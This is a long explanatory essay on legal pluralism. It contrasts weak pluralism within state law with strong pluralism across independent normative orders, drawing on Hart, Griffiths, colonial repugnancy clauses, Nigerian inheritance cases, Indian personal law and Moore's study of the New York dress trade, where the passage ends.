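# Strong and weak legal pluralism and what counts as law

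## What legal pluralism means and why "law" is disputed

Legal pluralism is the presence of more than one body of law in the same social setting. A country may have a civil code, village customs and religious courts, and one person may have to deal with all of them when marrying, inheriting or selling a field. Anthropologists first studied legal pluralism in colonies, where European law arrived among peoples who already had their own laws, and scholars have since described it in most other places too. In the United Kingdom, for example, couples who have an Islamic marriage without civil registration are married under Islamic law but not under state law. *Ubiquity of Legal Pluralism and Its Consequences* (Tamanaha, 2023) reports that more than half of Islamic marriages there are unregistered.

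"Legal pluralism" is also the name of a scholarly tradition. In *The Conceptual Problems Arising from Legal Pluralism*, Fabra-Zamora (2022) distinguishes this tradition from the situation it studies. Members of the tradition usually also oppose the view that law comes only from the state. Everyone in this debate accepts that people live by rules that no parliament made, but they disagree about whether those rules are law. The answer determines how much legal pluralism there is.

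### A sale of village land

Take an invented case. A farmer sells a field to a neighbour from another family, who borrows the price. The farmer inherited the field from his father, and he has a sister. Four sets of rules bear on the sale:

- The national land statute. Ownership passes when the seller signs a deed and a clerk enters it in the land register. The farmer's name is the only one in the register, so under the statute he is free to sell.
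- Village custom. Land that has come down through a family may not leave it unless the elders consent, and nobody has asked them.
- The religious law that the family follows. Each child has a fixed share in a dead parent's property, so part of the field is the sister's and the farmer cannot sell the whole.
- The written code of the credit association that lends the neighbour the money. Two members must vouch for anyone who borrows to buy land. A committee hears complaints, the members can amend the code at their yearly meeting, and a borrower who breaks it gets no more credit from any of them.

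The neighbour may hold a flawless deed to a field that the village still regards as the family's. Under the religious rule, he has bought only the brother's part. The association can cut him off if no one vouched for him, whatever the register shows.

Conflicts of this kind are common. According to a 2005 World Bank background paper that Tamanaha quotes, customary tenure covered 75% of the land in most African countries and 90% of land transactions in countries like Mozambique and Ghana. Custom often divides rights in land among many people. One may fish from a reef, another may take coconuts from a grove, and a third may cross the land or have a say in its use. Tamanaha adds that people can lose these rights when the state registers a single title.

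Each of the four sets of rules is a normative order, a set of rules that a group maintains and enforces in some way, whether or not anyone calls it law. State law is the rules that state institutions make, adopt or enforce, such as the land statute. Fabra-Zamora describes customary law as the traditional norms and methods of settling disputes that govern the life of many groups in the Global South. Religious law is the institutionalised norms of the major religions, including canon law, sharia and Jewish law, and it operates even where a state does not recognise it. Private rules are the rules that an association, a trade or a firm makes for its own members. "Customary law" and "religious law" are established terms, and even people who doubt that either is law in the full sense use them.

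Weak legal pluralism exists where one state's law contains different bodies of rules for different groups or matters. If the land statute required the elders' consent in this district, the custom would count as law because the statute recognized it.

Strong legal pluralism exists where legal orders that do not belong to a single system coexist in one social group. The elders' veto is an example if the villagers treat it as binding law whether or not a statute recognizes it.

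The terms "weak" and "strong" come from the legal scholar John Griffiths, who used them in an attack on the state-centred view of law. Gordon Woodman (1998), in *Ideological Combat and Social Observation*, prefers "state law pluralism" for the weak kind and "deep legal pluralism" for the strong kind. The weak kind need not involve custom or religion. In Woodman's example, a state has one set of rules for sales between merchants and another for sales between ordinary people.

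### Hart's primary and secondary rules

Whether the elders' veto is law depends on what makes any rule law. Much of the later argument starts from the answer the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart divided rules into two kinds. Primary rules govern conduct, for example by forbidding theft or requiring people to keep their animals off other people's crops and repay what they borrow. Secondary rules are about the primary rules. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism*, Hart explains that they set out how people can find out what the primary rules are, introduce new ones, drop or change old ones, and establish conclusively that someone has broken one.

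Suppose a hamlet has only primary rules, one of which forbids grazing goats on another family's plot. *Social Rules at the Foundations of Law*, a set of lecture slides on Hart, lists three defects of such an arrangement. The rules are uncertain, because two families who disagree about whether the ban covers fallow land have nowhere to look for an answer. They are static, because nobody has the power to change the ban when the hamlet switches from goats to bees. And the social pressure that enforces them is inefficient, because when one family accuses another of breaking the ban, no one has authority to decide whether it did, and the neighbours can only take sides.

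Suppose the villagers come to accept that a rule binds them if it is written in a book that the headwoman keeps. That is a rule of recognition, a test for which rules belong to the system. If they also accept that a yearly assembly may amend the book, they have a rule of change. If they accept the headwoman's rulings on complaints, they have a rule of adjudication. The United States also has a rule of recognition. In the example from Pomona College's *Primary and secondary rules*, Americans treat a measure as law if Congress has passed it and the President has signed it.

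The rule of recognition cannot get its authority from another legal rule, because a rule declaring the law binding would persuade only people who already accepted the law. It therefore exists only as long as people accept it, as another teaching page from Pomona College explains, and so the whole legal system rests on a social fact. Hart did not mean that everyone subject to the law must accept the rule. Tamanaha points to a passage in which Hart gives a British colony's rule of recognition as the rule that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law there. Hart does not say in that passage whether the colonised people accepted the rule.

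Hart called the step from primary rules alone to a union of primary and secondary rules a step from the pre-legal to the legal. EBSCO's *The Concept of Law by H. L. A. Hart* notes that this point was conceptual, not historical. On Tamanaha's reading, Hart denied that customary law and international law were law because neither had fully developed secondary rules. Tamanaha objects that Hart took his standard from state law, so anything unlike a state was bound to fall short of it. Fabra-Zamora answers that Hart's theory does not confine secondary rules to states. A village can have a legal system in Hart's sense if it has a settled way of identifying, changing and applying its customs, and people whose task it is to do so.

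These two readings are easier to reconcile than they look, since Tamanaha criticises Hart's conclusion and Fabra-Zamora defends what Hart's test permits. But the test gives an odd result in the land sale. The credit association passes easily because it has a written code, a procedure for amending it and a committee to apply it. The elders' custom governs far more of village life but may well fail if no one can say how it would change. Some critics complain that the test includes too much, even clubs and universities.

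### Facts, concepts and deference

Writers on legal pluralism ask at least three different questions, and they often offer an answer to one as if it settled another.

Which rules people actually follow is an empirical question. An observer could answer it for the village by watching whether the neighbour goes to the elders before he pays, whether the sister gets her share, and whether the members of the credit association turn a rule-breaker away.

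Observing what people do is not enough to tell which of those rules are law, because people also faithfully follow rules of politeness that hardly anyone considers law. The question is conceptual, and Fabra-Zamora argues that it has to come early, because someone who reports several legal orders in a village, rather than just several sets of norms, has already relied on some idea of what makes an order legal.

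Which rules deserve deference is a practical question for a judge, an official or the buyer, and the answers to the other two questions do not settle it. A judge might hold that the elders' veto is not law and still respect it, because overriding it would start a feud. She might also accept that a custom is law but refuse to enforce it. Tamanaha gives the example of customary rules under which women receive no land on divorce or on a husband's death.

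Fabra-Zamora also distinguishes the doctrinal question of which rules the judges of a given system must apply. A lawyer can usually look up the answer, but it doesn't settle the other three questions.

*Legal Pluralism and Analytical Jurisprudence*, an article in a Canadian law journal, criticizes pluralists for conflating the conceptual question with the others when they attack legal philosophers. The criticism is fair. The figures on African land show that a lawyer who studies only statutes will misunderstand most land transactions in some countries, but a philosopher who classes custom as a kind of rule other than law can accept all those figures.

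Still, deciding what counts as law can have major practical consequences. In *Wi Parata v Bishop of Wellington* (1877), a case that Tamanaha discusses, Chief Justice Prendergast of New Zealand called the Treaty of Waitangi between the British Crown and Māori chiefdoms "a simple nullity", on the ground that people without law or government could not make a treaty. He also set aside two colonial statutes that had recognised Māori customary rights in property. He reasoned that no such body of law existed and that a statute could not create it by mentioning it. Māori communities nonetheless continued to live under their customs for some time.

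Woodman reports that several anthropologists were inclined to abandon the concept of law, and that by the 1980s fieldworkers worried little about whether what they studied counted as law. Ignoring the question seems reasonable in fieldwork, but it worked less well for people under colonial government. In *Legal pluralism, social theory, and the state*, von Benda-Beckmann and Turner (2018) explain that officials could disregard "custom" at will but were to some extent bound by "customary law". In the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, the government had promised to recognise *adat*, the local customary law. The Dutch scholar Van Vollenhoven, who wrote on *adat* from the 1900s, studied how officials misrepresented it, and his work showed that the government had taken large tracts of land illegally.

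### From many jurisdictions to a field of study

The idea that law belongs to the state is fairly recent. Medieval Europe had imperial, royal and church law, as well as the laws of barons, cities, villages, guilds and merchants, many with their own tribunals. Between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, states built legal bureaucracies and absorbed most of these bodies of law. Tamanaha writes that this process was largely complete by late in the nineteenth century, though no state ever quite finished it. According to Von Benda-Beckmann and Turner, as this happened people stopped expecting to find law in every society and came to expect it only where there was a state.

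The historian Caroline Humfress (2023), in *Legal Pluralism's Other*, warns against describing the earlier world as legal pluralism. She argues that the concept presupposes modern state law, since "non-state", "customary" and "religious" law are all names for what lies outside it. One of her examples is *A Thousand Judgements*, a Persian casebook of the 620s or 630s compiled by a judge and theologian. Its modern editor finds the pious preface strangely unlike the legal chapters. Humfress thinks the compiler would have seen no gap, because for him the study of cases was itself a religious discipline. Many courts did exist side by side, but her argument counts against sorting them into "state" and "non-state" at a time when few people would have drawn that line.

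European empires brought the modern idea of law to peoples who already had their own laws. The British mostly ruled through local chiefs and left the rural population under existing customs on land, marriage, injuries and inheritance, though they could reject customs that offended British ideas of justice. They presented this as enlightened policy. Tamanaha attributes it to the long repression and expensive new institutions that replacing the customary systems would have required. Other outsiders had shaped those systems before the Europeans came. In *Legal Pluralism*, the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry (1988) cites Java, where settlers from China and Vietnam, Indian states, Chinese traders and Islamic missionaries had all influenced local law before the Dutch arrived. After independence, many governments set out to build a single national law, and most have made little progress.

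The French sociologist Georges Gurvitch was writing about legal pluralism in 1935, but the term became common among scholars only in the 1970s. Woodman traces its early use through three legal scholars. John Gilissen edited *Le pluralisme juridique* (1971), in which Jacques Vanderlinden defined legal pluralism as the existence within a given society of different legal mechanisms that apply to identical situations. Barry Hooker's *Legal Pluralism* (1975) surveyed the systems that colonial rule had produced in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Hooker counted any situation in which two or more laws interact as legal pluralism.

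From the late 1970s, researchers took the idea back to Europe and the United States and looked for other legal orders in factories, universities and neighbourhoods. Merry calls this the "new" legal pluralism and notes that many of its leading figures had begun their careers in former colonies. In 1981 a group of scholars founded the Commission on Legal Pluralism at Bellagio in Italy. Anne Griffiths (2011) recalls in *Pursuing Legal Pluralism* that they argued heatedly from the outset about what to call law other than state law. John Griffiths had drafted his own answer in 1979 and published it as "What is Legal Pluralism?" in the Journal of Legal Pluralism and Unofficial Law (1986). He complained that Gilissen and Vanderlinden had mixed two different things under one name, and that most of Hooker's examples were arrangements states had made within their own law.

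## Weak legal pluralism, in which the state decides what else is law

The three legal scholars Griffiths criticised all accepted that law exists outside the state. They also counted arrangements inside state law as legal pluralism. Woodman compares what each of them required to call a situation plural.

Gilissen set pluralism against "monism", the view that the state is the only source of law, and insisted that custom is law too. But he also counted as pluralism cases in which one state has separate rules, judges or standards of proof for commercial disputes. Woodman infers that Gilissen thought these internal cases less important. Gilissen's account is not a full definition, because he never explained what sort of contact between two bodies of law makes a situation plural.

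Vanderlinden added the requirement that the different legal "mechanisms" apply to identical situations. These mechanisms could be single rules, clusters of rules or institutions. Where the rules covered different situations, he spoke only of a "plurality of law". He divided legal pluralism into controlled and independent pluralism, which roughly match Griffiths's weak and strong pluralism respectively. In controlled pluralism, the competing mechanisms all sit within state law, and an overriding rule can nearly always settle which prevails. In independent pluralism, state law is only one of the elements, and the elements may contradict each other outright.

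The meaning of "identical situations" turned out to be unclear. Vanderlinden's own examples include officials who live under special rules, so he must have thought a situation involving an official could be identical to one that did not. Woodman adds that the requirement seems to rule out medieval Europe, where church law and royal law governed many of the same people but seldom governed matters that both classified in the same way. By 1989 Vanderlinden had concluded that a pluralistic legal system was impossible. He redefined legal pluralism as the situation of an individual to whom mechanisms from different legal orders may apply. Woodman replies that the new definition proves nothing about pluralism within one system, because it excludes that possibility from the start.

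Hooker's test of interacting laws was in theory the broadest of the three, because he counted any system of obligation as "a law", but he drew on the narrowest material, mostly arrangements that states had made within their own law. He thought this reasonable because state law often prevails when it conflicts with other law. These arrangements govern marriage and inheritance for a large part of the world's population, though Griffiths later dismissed most of them as mere diversity within one legal system.

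### How a state admits other rules

The most direct way for a state to make custom law is to adopt it by statute or constitution. Demian (2014), in *On the Repugnance of Customary Law*, examines Papua New Guinea, whose 1975 constitution makes custom part of the country's "underlying law". Courts must apply a custom unless it conflicts with the constitution or a statute, or is "repugnant to the general principles of humanity". An act of 2000 also requires them to prefer custom to the common law inherited from the country's colonisers. Judges still have to find out what the custom is, usually from witnesses.

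Under a system of personal law, the rules that apply to a person depend on their community rather than on where they live. A statute directs judges to apply Hindu rules to Hindus and Muslim rules to Muslims, normally in family matters and inheritance. The court first establishes which community the parties belong to and then looks for the rule in a code, a religious text or its own precedents. The same court may therefore divide identical property differently for families from different communities.

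The state can also let religious or customary courts decide cases under their own rules. In Israel, rabbinical courts have exclusive jurisdiction over the marriage and divorce of Jewish citizens and residents. The judges apply Jewish law, but the state pays them, a 1953 statute defines their jurisdiction, and the Supreme Court can set aside decisions that exceed it. Chiefs' courts and local customary courts in many African countries are in a similar position.

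Under England's Arbitration Act 1996, two people can agree to have a private tribunal settle their dispute by Jewish or Islamic principles instead of a national law. If a court gives the winner permission to enforce the tribunal's award, the award has the force of a judgment. A court can refuse permission. In *Soleimany v Soleimany* (1998), a father and son had smuggled carpets out of Iran and quarrelled over the proceeds. The Beth Din, a rabbinical tribunal, awarded the son money because under Jewish law the smuggling did not affect his rights against his father. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce the award because doing so would have meant helping to divide the profits of a crime.

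In all four methods, state institutions set the conditions under which outside rules count in court. British colonial governments put their main condition in a single phrase.

### An inheritance claim under the repugnancy test

Lawyers ordinarily call two provisions "repugnant" when they contradict each other, without implying a moral judgement. Demian finds the word used in a moral sense in colonial legislation from the mid-nineteenth century. Her earliest example is an 1849 ordinance in Natal, now part of South Africa, which preserved customary law unless it was repugnant to principles of humanity that "the whole civilized world" recognised.

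Lagos received its repugnancy clause in the 1876 ordinance that set up the colony's Supreme Court (Taiwo, 2009, *Repugnancy clause and its impact on customary law*). The ordinance let people keep the benefit of existing laws and customs, provided that these were not repugnant to "natural justice, equity and good conscience" and did not conflict with local legislation. The judges in *D.W. Lewis & Others v Bankole & Others* (1909) said the court "may" enforce a custom that meets those conditions. A later statute for Northern Nigeria uses "shall" instead, which makes enforcement a duty.

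Someone who relies on a custom must first prove that it exists. The court then considers whether the custom is repugnant, incompatible with any statute, directly or by implication, or contrary to public policy. Only a custom that is proved and passes these tests has the force of law in court.

The High Court of Lagos (1961) applied the test in an inheritance dispute a year after Nigerian independence. Momodu Lawani had died in 1929 without a will, leaving five properties. He had two sons by one wife, Sadatu, and a daughter, Marian, by another, Iya. Marian administered the estate until she died in 1957, and her half-brothers then began to keep all the rent from a house at 153 Igbosere Road. Marian's only child sued them. She relied on a Yoruba custom called *Igikankan*, which divides a man's property into equal shares, one for each mother's children. Under this custom, Marian would have had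 half the house and her brothers a quarter each, whereas an equal division among the children would have given each a third.

The brothers denied that any such custom existed. The evidence for it came from Isaac Faturoti, a witness with the same surname as Marian's husband. He gave the example of a man whose three wives had borne two children, one child and three children respectively. Each wife's children together take a third of the property, and if the only child dies, that child's own children take his or her place. Justice Udoma accepted this evidence and found as a fact that the custom was well established among the Yoruba of Lagos.

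The brothers' second argument was that the custom was repugnant because "equality is equity", an old maxim of the English courts of equity. Taiwo reports the Nigerian scholar Fabunmi's warning that if customs were judged by the technical rules of English equity, every custom that differed from them would fail. Udoma did not discuss the maxim. He found nothing repugnant in the custom and noted that the Federal Supreme Court had already upheld it in 1958, under the name *Idi-Igi*, in *Danmole v Dawodu*. Nobody cited a statute that prevented the court from applying the custom. The brothers also claimed that Marian had given up her share at a family meeting, but Udoma did not believe them. He declared that the granddaughter owned half the house and was entitled to half of all future rent.

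Ten years later, in *Administrator-General v. Marian Amoke Olubamiwo* (1971), a state official objected to the same custom. A man with five children by one wife and a three-year-old by the other had died, leaving about £1,100. The Administrator-General, who was handling the estate, asked a customary court which rule applied. Its president replied that each wife's children should have half, which gave the three-year-old as much as the other five together. The Administrator-General rejected this as "inequitable". Justice Lambo called the official's opinion "totally irrelevant" and held that the official was bound by the customary court's answer because he had asked for it.

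According to Lambo's summary of the 1958 decision, when descendants disagree about the division, the head of the family may choose equal shares for each child instead, a newer method called *Ori-Ojori* that families had adopted to avoid litigation. Udoma had not mentioned this qualification, though the Lawani family plainly disagreed. The custom he enforced was therefore simpler than the one the Federal Supreme Court had described.

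Even the judges who applied the test were unsure what it meant. Acting Chief Justice Speed, at an earlier stage of the Lewis case, admitted that he was not sure what "natural justice and good conscience" meant. The legal scholar Allott thought that the whole phrase amounted to fairness. In 1931 the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for the colonies, ruled that a court could accept or reject a custom but could not turn a barbarous custom into a milder one.

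Taiwo writes that most African countries dropped the clause at independence, while Nigeria kept it. He counts Zambia among those that dropped it, although Amaechi and Mildner, in *The Dormant Clause*, quote a repugnancy clause from Zambia's Local Courts Act. The clause is still very important in Nigeria, where, Anthony Diala points out, customary law is not directly subject to the Bill of Rights and hardly any other legislation controls it. Taiwo credits the clause with removing harsh customs but would replace it with South Africa's approach, in which courts measure custom against the constitution. In Papua New Guinea, Demian found, local judges have been even fonder of the phrase about "the general principles of humanity" than the foreign judges before them, so the clause is not simply a foreign relic.

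### Ottoman millets and Indian personal laws

The Ottoman Empire is the usual historical example of a state that let religious communities run their own family law. These communities, such as the Greek Orthodox, the Armenians and the Jews, were called *millets*. The sultan confirmed a new Orthodox patriarch with a diploma that listed the patriarch's powers. Church and rabbinical courts dealt with marriage, divorce and many inheritances among their own members, while Islamic judges heard disputes that involved a Muslim. Christians and Jews could also take disputes among themselves to an Islamic judge, and many did when Islamic rules suited them better.

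This was less of a system than the textbook version suggests. The historian Benjamin Braude argued in 1982 that the story of a uniform arrangement dating from the conquest of Constantinople in 1453 was largely a later myth. The communities got government-approved written constitutions only in the 1860s. It's also unclear how much of the arrangement was "weak" pluralism. The sultan's diploma explains why Ottoman officials would back a bishop's ruling, but not why an Orthodox couple felt bound by church law, which is much older than the empire.

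The state's role is easier to see in India. In 1772 Warren Hastings, the British governor of Bengal, had the courts apply the Qur'an to Muslims and the Hindu *shastras* to Hindus in matters of inheritance, marriage and caste. Many Muslims instead followed local customs, some of which gave daughters no inheritance. In 1937 the colonial legislature chose one body of non-state rules over another when it passed the Shariat Application Act, which replaced those customs with Islamic law for most family matters, though not for agricultural land. After independence, parliament rewrote Hindu law in acts passed in 1955 and 1956, which banned polygamy, allowed divorce and also covered Sikhs, Jains and Buddhists. It left most Muslim family law uncodified.

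Indian judges have not agreed on whether such rules are state law. In 1951 the Bombay High Court held in *State of Bombay v Narasu Appa Mali* that personal laws were not "laws in force" in the constitution's sense, so courts could not test them against fundamental rights. In *Shayara Bano* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down instant divorce, in which a Muslim husband ended a marriage by pronouncing the word *talaq* three times. All five judges considered the short 1937 act. Two of the three in the majority reasoned that it had turned the practice into state law, which made the practice subject to the constitution. The third thought the practice invalid because it was contrary to Islamic law. The two dissenters regarded it as part of a religion that the constitution protects.

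India's constitution directs the state to work towards one civil code for all citizens, but courts cannot enforce that direction. Goa has had a largely common code since Portuguese rule. Uttarakhand became the first state to enact one after independence, and its Uniform Civil Code took effect on 27 January 2025. It replaces the separate religious laws on marriage, divorce and inheritance. The code bans polygamy, lets sons and daughters inherit equally, and requires couples to register their marriages. Unmarried couples who live together must also register or risk jail. The code exempts the Scheduled Tribes, communities with a special constitutional status, so some customary law remains in force.

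Opponents went to court within weeks, and in February 2025 the Uttarakhand High Court ordered the state government to respond to their petitions against the code, which they said invaded privacy, especially by registering unmarried couples, and overrode Muslim family law. The same month, Gujarat appointed a committee to consider a code of its own, under Ranjana Desai, the retired Supreme Court judge who had led the drafting in Uttarakhand. Assam took a narrower course in November 2025, when its legislature made polygamy a crime, again exempting the Scheduled Tribes.

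### The case for a single legal order

Those who think that only the state's law is law can offer a better argument than the state's power. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) and *The Authority of Law* (1979), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz listed three features that distinguish a legal system from the rules of a club. The officials of a legal system claim authority to regulate any kind of behaviour. They also claim that this authority is supreme, so that they may permit, restrict or forbid every other body of rules among the same people. Finally, a legal system is "open", meaning that it gives binding force to rules that are not part of it, such as contracts, the rules of associations or foreign law.

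The village credit association's committee can expel a borrower but doesn't claim any right to abolish the land registry, whereas the state's officials do claim the right to dissolve the association. Raz's idea of openness also fits the Lagos case well. The court used *igikankan* to decide who owned the house, though no legislature had written it, because an ordinance gave it effect. On this view, weak pluralism describes an open legal system from the inside.

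Raz was describing what officials claim, and more than one set of officials can claim supremacy over the same people. Some religious authorities, for example, have claimed supremacy over kings. His test excludes the credit association, but it cannot guarantee that state law is the only law.

The practical arguments for letting the state decide don't depend on Raz. The tenants at Igbosere Road had to pay one side of the family or the other, so someone had to decide which of two competing bodies of rules applied. People also need to know the rule before they marry or buy, and a published act is easier to find out about than a custom that one witness describes after the dispute has begun. Legislation can also make inheritance more equal. A Hindu daughter in India has had the same right as a son in joint family property since 2005, while under the Sunni rules that Indian courts apply, a daughter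 takes half of a son's share. Finally, voters can remove legislators who pass a bad inheritance law, but most villagers have no comparable way to remove their elders.

These arguments do not all support the same conclusion. Finality requires someone to make the final decision, and a state can do that while keeping five personal laws. Equality counts against keeping them. The argument from knowable rules raises a difficulty for the repugnancy test, because no one could be sure that a custom was good law until a judge had ruled on it. The argument from accountability is only as strong as people's right to vote, and few of the people whose customs the Lagos courts judged in 1909 had any say in choosing the colony's lawmakers.

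Simon Roberts, in *Against Legal Pluralism*, also wants to keep the word "law" for the state's law, though he has no wish to defend the state. He welcomes the pluralists' demonstration that not all social order comes from above, but he objects to the label "law". He argues that our idea of law grew up with secular government in Europe and then with the management of colonies, and came to mean a specialised activity with clear boundaries. Calling elders' deliberations "law" suggests that they too are separate from kinship, religion and politics, which may be untrue. Lawyers who mean to rescue a neglected practice end up telling the people concerned what their practice is. Roberts would begin with the participants' own categories, and he adds that participants may not think of themselves as choosing between separate "orders".

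Franz von Benda-Beckmann, in *Who's Afraid of Legal Pluralism?*, answers that a concept for comparing societies need not include all this. His own concept of law covers ideas about how things are and ought to be, which people assert as valid for some group or territory and which attach definite consequences to what people do. The researcher then has to find out whether a given society separates such ideas from religion, entrusts them to specialists or writes them down. The concept does not imply that every society has law. In reply to the charge of ethnocentrism, he argues that the critics themselves impose a European idea if they deny that the norms of the Minangkabau of Sumatra are legal because they differ from European law. He also finds the state-based definition circular, since it makes rules legal if a legal institution issues them, and an institution legal if it issues legal rules.

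The charge of circularity does little to weaken Roberts's argument, because he was describing a history, not offering a formula. Von Benda-Beckmann is more convincing on comparison, because researchers can measure the separateness that Roberts regards as part of the idea of law, and can find it absent. But they could do the same work under the heading of "normative order", and Roberts would not object. Von Benda-Beckmann accepts that his concept is useless to a judge, who has to choose one law and cannot "apply" legal pluralism. Udoma had to choose between giving the granddaughter half the house and giving her a third, whereas an anthropologist in Lagos that year could have recorded both methods of division and which families used each.

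## Strong legal pluralism and Griffiths's case for it

In "What is Legal Pluralism?" (1986), Griffiths set out to establish a "descriptive" conception of legal pluralism that would serve anthropologists rather than judges. It would let researchers compare the amount and type of pluralism in different societies. Gilissen and Vanderlinden had been opening up a new field, so they included almost anything that looked worth studying. As Woodman explains, Griffiths was drawing up a programme of research, and he wanted a narrower concept. He also wrote polemically, counting "simple debunking" among his aims and saying that the concept had had a "combative infancy".

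### From legal centralism to many legal orders

Griffiths argued against what he called legal centralism, which he described as the view that law "is and should be the law of the state". On this view, state law is and should be the same for everyone, exclude all other law, and be administered by a single set of state institutions. Churches, families, voluntary associations and businesses have rules too, but legal centralism holds that these are lesser rules that are, and ought to be, subordinate to the state.

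Griffiths objected that legal centralism confuses what is with what should be. A person can want the state's law to be the only law, as supporters of a uniform civil code in India do, without believing that it already is. Griffiths called legal centralism an ideology because he thought lawyers had mistaken this wish for a description. Shahar (2008), in *State, Society and the Relations Between Them*, quotes his hope that a descriptive conception of law would "break the stranglehold" of the centralist idea. Humfress reads Griffiths's article as an attack on a modern myth that each state has one society and each society has one law.

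If legal centralism is a claim that states make about themselves, a researcher has to test it by looking at what people do, because statutes contain the same claim. Griffiths therefore defined legal pluralism as the "state of affairs, for any social field", in which there is "behavior pursuant to more than one legal order".

A "social field" here is any setting in which people deal with one another, not necessarily a country or a territory. The word "behavior" means that people must act on both sets of rules; having both on paper is not enough. In the invented land sale, there is legal pluralism if buyers both register their deeds and ask the elders for consent. If nobody has asked the elders for fifty years, their veto doesn't count, even if they remember it well. Griffiths wrote of legal "orders" because he thought "system" suggested something complete, tidy and unchanging.

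Griffiths defined law as the self-regulation of a social group or setting that can make rules and get people to follow them. By this definition, villages, trades and churches have law, as states do. The legal scholar Marc Galanter had made a parallel case in 1981 from the study of disputes, and he called the ways people settle them outside the state "indigenous law".

Nearly everyone belongs to several self-regulating groups at once, so on Griffiths's view nearly everyone lives under several legal orders. That makes legal pluralism an ordinary feature of social life, as common in New York as in a former colony.

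Most of Griffiths's case is hard to deny, and a legal centralist can accept that trades and villages regulate themselves. The dispute is over his definition, which counts this self-regulation as law, and his observations about behaviour cannot establish that definition. It also seems to include etiquette and fashion, an objection that eventually led Griffiths to give up the concept.

### Why weak pluralism did not count

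Griffiths counted arrangements within state law as legal pluralism only in what he called the "weak" sense. Vanderlinden's test depended on "identical situations", and Griffiths asked who decides that two situations are identical. Whether a merchant's sale and a private sale are the same kind of act depends only on how the law classifies them, and a code with separate rules for merchants classifies their sales as different.

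Every legal system has different rules for different groups, such as tenants and owners or children and adults. Griffiths thought that calling this pluralism would make every legal system plural by definition, so he called it diversity. He described weak pluralism as "merely a feature of the arrangement of state law", which means a researcher could discover it from written sources alone.

Merry lists several difficulties that these arrangements cause for the people who live under them. Officials must decide which group a person belongs to, when the group's law applies, and whether the person can choose a different law. In colonial Africa, educated Africans resented courts that judged them under African rather than European law. Griffiths, however, considered these questions internal to state law. He thought a scholar who treated the answers as a description of society had accepted the state's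 claim to regulate everything.

Georges Gurvitch had made a similar distinction half a century earlier. As Woodman summarises it, Gurvitch separated "formal" sources of law, such as statutes and court practice, from the "primary" sources that give them their authority and effect. Someone who recognises many formal sources can still be a monist, if he thinks they all get their authority from the state. On Gurvitch's view, real pluralism requires more than one primary source, and he found such sources in trade unions, cooperatives, factories and churches.

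Woodman agrees that the two kinds of pluralism differ, but he doubts that the weak kind is only doctrine. State power is often effective, and officials often exercise it according to the rules, so a statement of the formal law can accurately describe part of social life. The Lagos inheritance case supports him, since the court's ruling on *igikankan* decided who could demand half the rent. Woodman also finds it ironic that Griffiths, by treating state law as a special case, preserved the sharp boundary that legal centralists insist on between state law and everything else. Shahar adds that the distinction presupposes a state with clear edges.

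### Ehrlich, Pospisil and Smith

Griffiths drew on earlier writers to explain where the other legal orders come from. The earliest was Eugen Ehrlich, an Austrian legal scholar who taught in Czernowitz, the capital of Bukovina, at the eastern end of the Habsburg Empire. Ehrlich argued that law grows out of the internal practices of associations, including families, villages and firms as well as formal bodies. He called the resulting rules living law. For example, the Austrian civil code let children who supported themselves keep what they earned, but among the Romanian peasants of Bukovina parents went on collecting their children's pay, and the children put up with it.

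Griffiths took from Ehrlich the idea that an association produces its own regulation, which as a whole is a legal order. In *Eugen Ehrlich, Living Law, and Plural Legalities*, Nelken distinguishes "law beyond the law", "law without the state" and "order without law" as three ideas that later writers developed from Ehrlich's concept of living law. Griffiths's case depends on "law without the state", because a legal centralist can accept that order exists without law. Nelken also warns against reading Ehrlich mainly as a defender of ethnic or self-governing communities.

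The anthropologist Leopold Pospisil, who studied the Kapauku of western New Guinea, held that every functioning group within a society has its own legal order. He arranged these groups in levels. Each group belongs to a larger one, and nobody belongs to two groups on the same level. A person is therefore subject to one legal order at every level, and the orders at different levels can contradict each other. A society as a whole need not have a legal order, and the Kapauku did not.

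Griffiths thought this picture was too neat because it has no place for groups that cut across the levels, such as "clubs, guilds, churches, factories and gangs". For example, if the village credit association has members in three villages but only a few families in each, it isn't part of any village and doesn't contain a whole one.

M. G. Smith, another anthropologist, described society as made up of corporations, by which he meant lasting, organised groups that each had their own legal order. Griffiths liked the idea of treating all of a group's self-regulation as one unit. But Smith, like Pospisil, began with a whole society and located the groups inside it. His scheme also depended on organised groups, although people can develop binding rules without being organised.

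Griffiths found the concept he needed in an article by the anthropologist Sally Falk Moore. *Law and Social Change* (1973) proposed that anthropologists working in complex societies should study the "semi-autonomous social field". Moore identifies such a field by "the fact that it can generate rules and coerce or induce compliance to them". It may be an organisation, several organisations that do business together, or a loose network with no organisation.

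The field is only semi-autonomous because rules and decisions from the larger world can affect it, sometimes at the invitation of people inside it. Moore thought that complete autonomy and complete domination were both rare. Even prisons and armies have an underlife that the official rules don't control. States may have a near monopoly on the legitimate use of force, but not on other ways of making people comply. She cites the sociologist Max Weber's observation that private organisations typically punish members by excluding them and cutting off the benefits of membership.

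The concept removed the difficulties Griffiths had found in Pospisil and Smith. Fields can overlap in any pattern, so a researcher does not have to assign a gang or a factory to a level, and can begin with one field without first mapping the whole society. In 1988 Merry described it as the most durable and widely used concept of its kind.

### The dress trade in New York

Moore's first example was the production of expensive ready-made dresses. She did no fieldwork in the trade and relied on books and people in the business, chiefly one informant who had many years of contact with it. Her account takes the workshops' point of view.

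A firm called a jobber designed the dresses, showed them to shops and supplied the cloth. A contractor cut and sewed them in a separate workshop. Several people stood between the two and could make or ruin the contractor's season:

- The jobber's production man decided how much work each contractor got, and bargained over the price of each style.
- The jobber's examiner inspected the finished dresses and could send them back.
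- The contractor's "floor lady" supervised the workroom, bargained with the production man and was also the main union representative in the shop.
- The union's business agent, a full-time employee of the union, checked that both the contractor and the workers kept to the union contract.

The legally binding contract set wages and hours, and Moore writes that nobody could have made a profit without regularly breaking it. Each design sold only briefly, so in the busy season people worked far more hours than the contract allowed. In slack months the contractor had to pay workers who had nothing to do, and a floor lady might draw her pay while she was on a cruise.

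The business agent knew all this and did not enforce the contract to the letter. In return, the contractor gave him whisky at Christmas and presents when his children were born or graduated. The contractor might visit him in hospital, find him a doctor or get career advice for his son. The floor lady made dresses for his wife, substantial gifts at a retail price of $300 each. Production men and examiners also received gifts.

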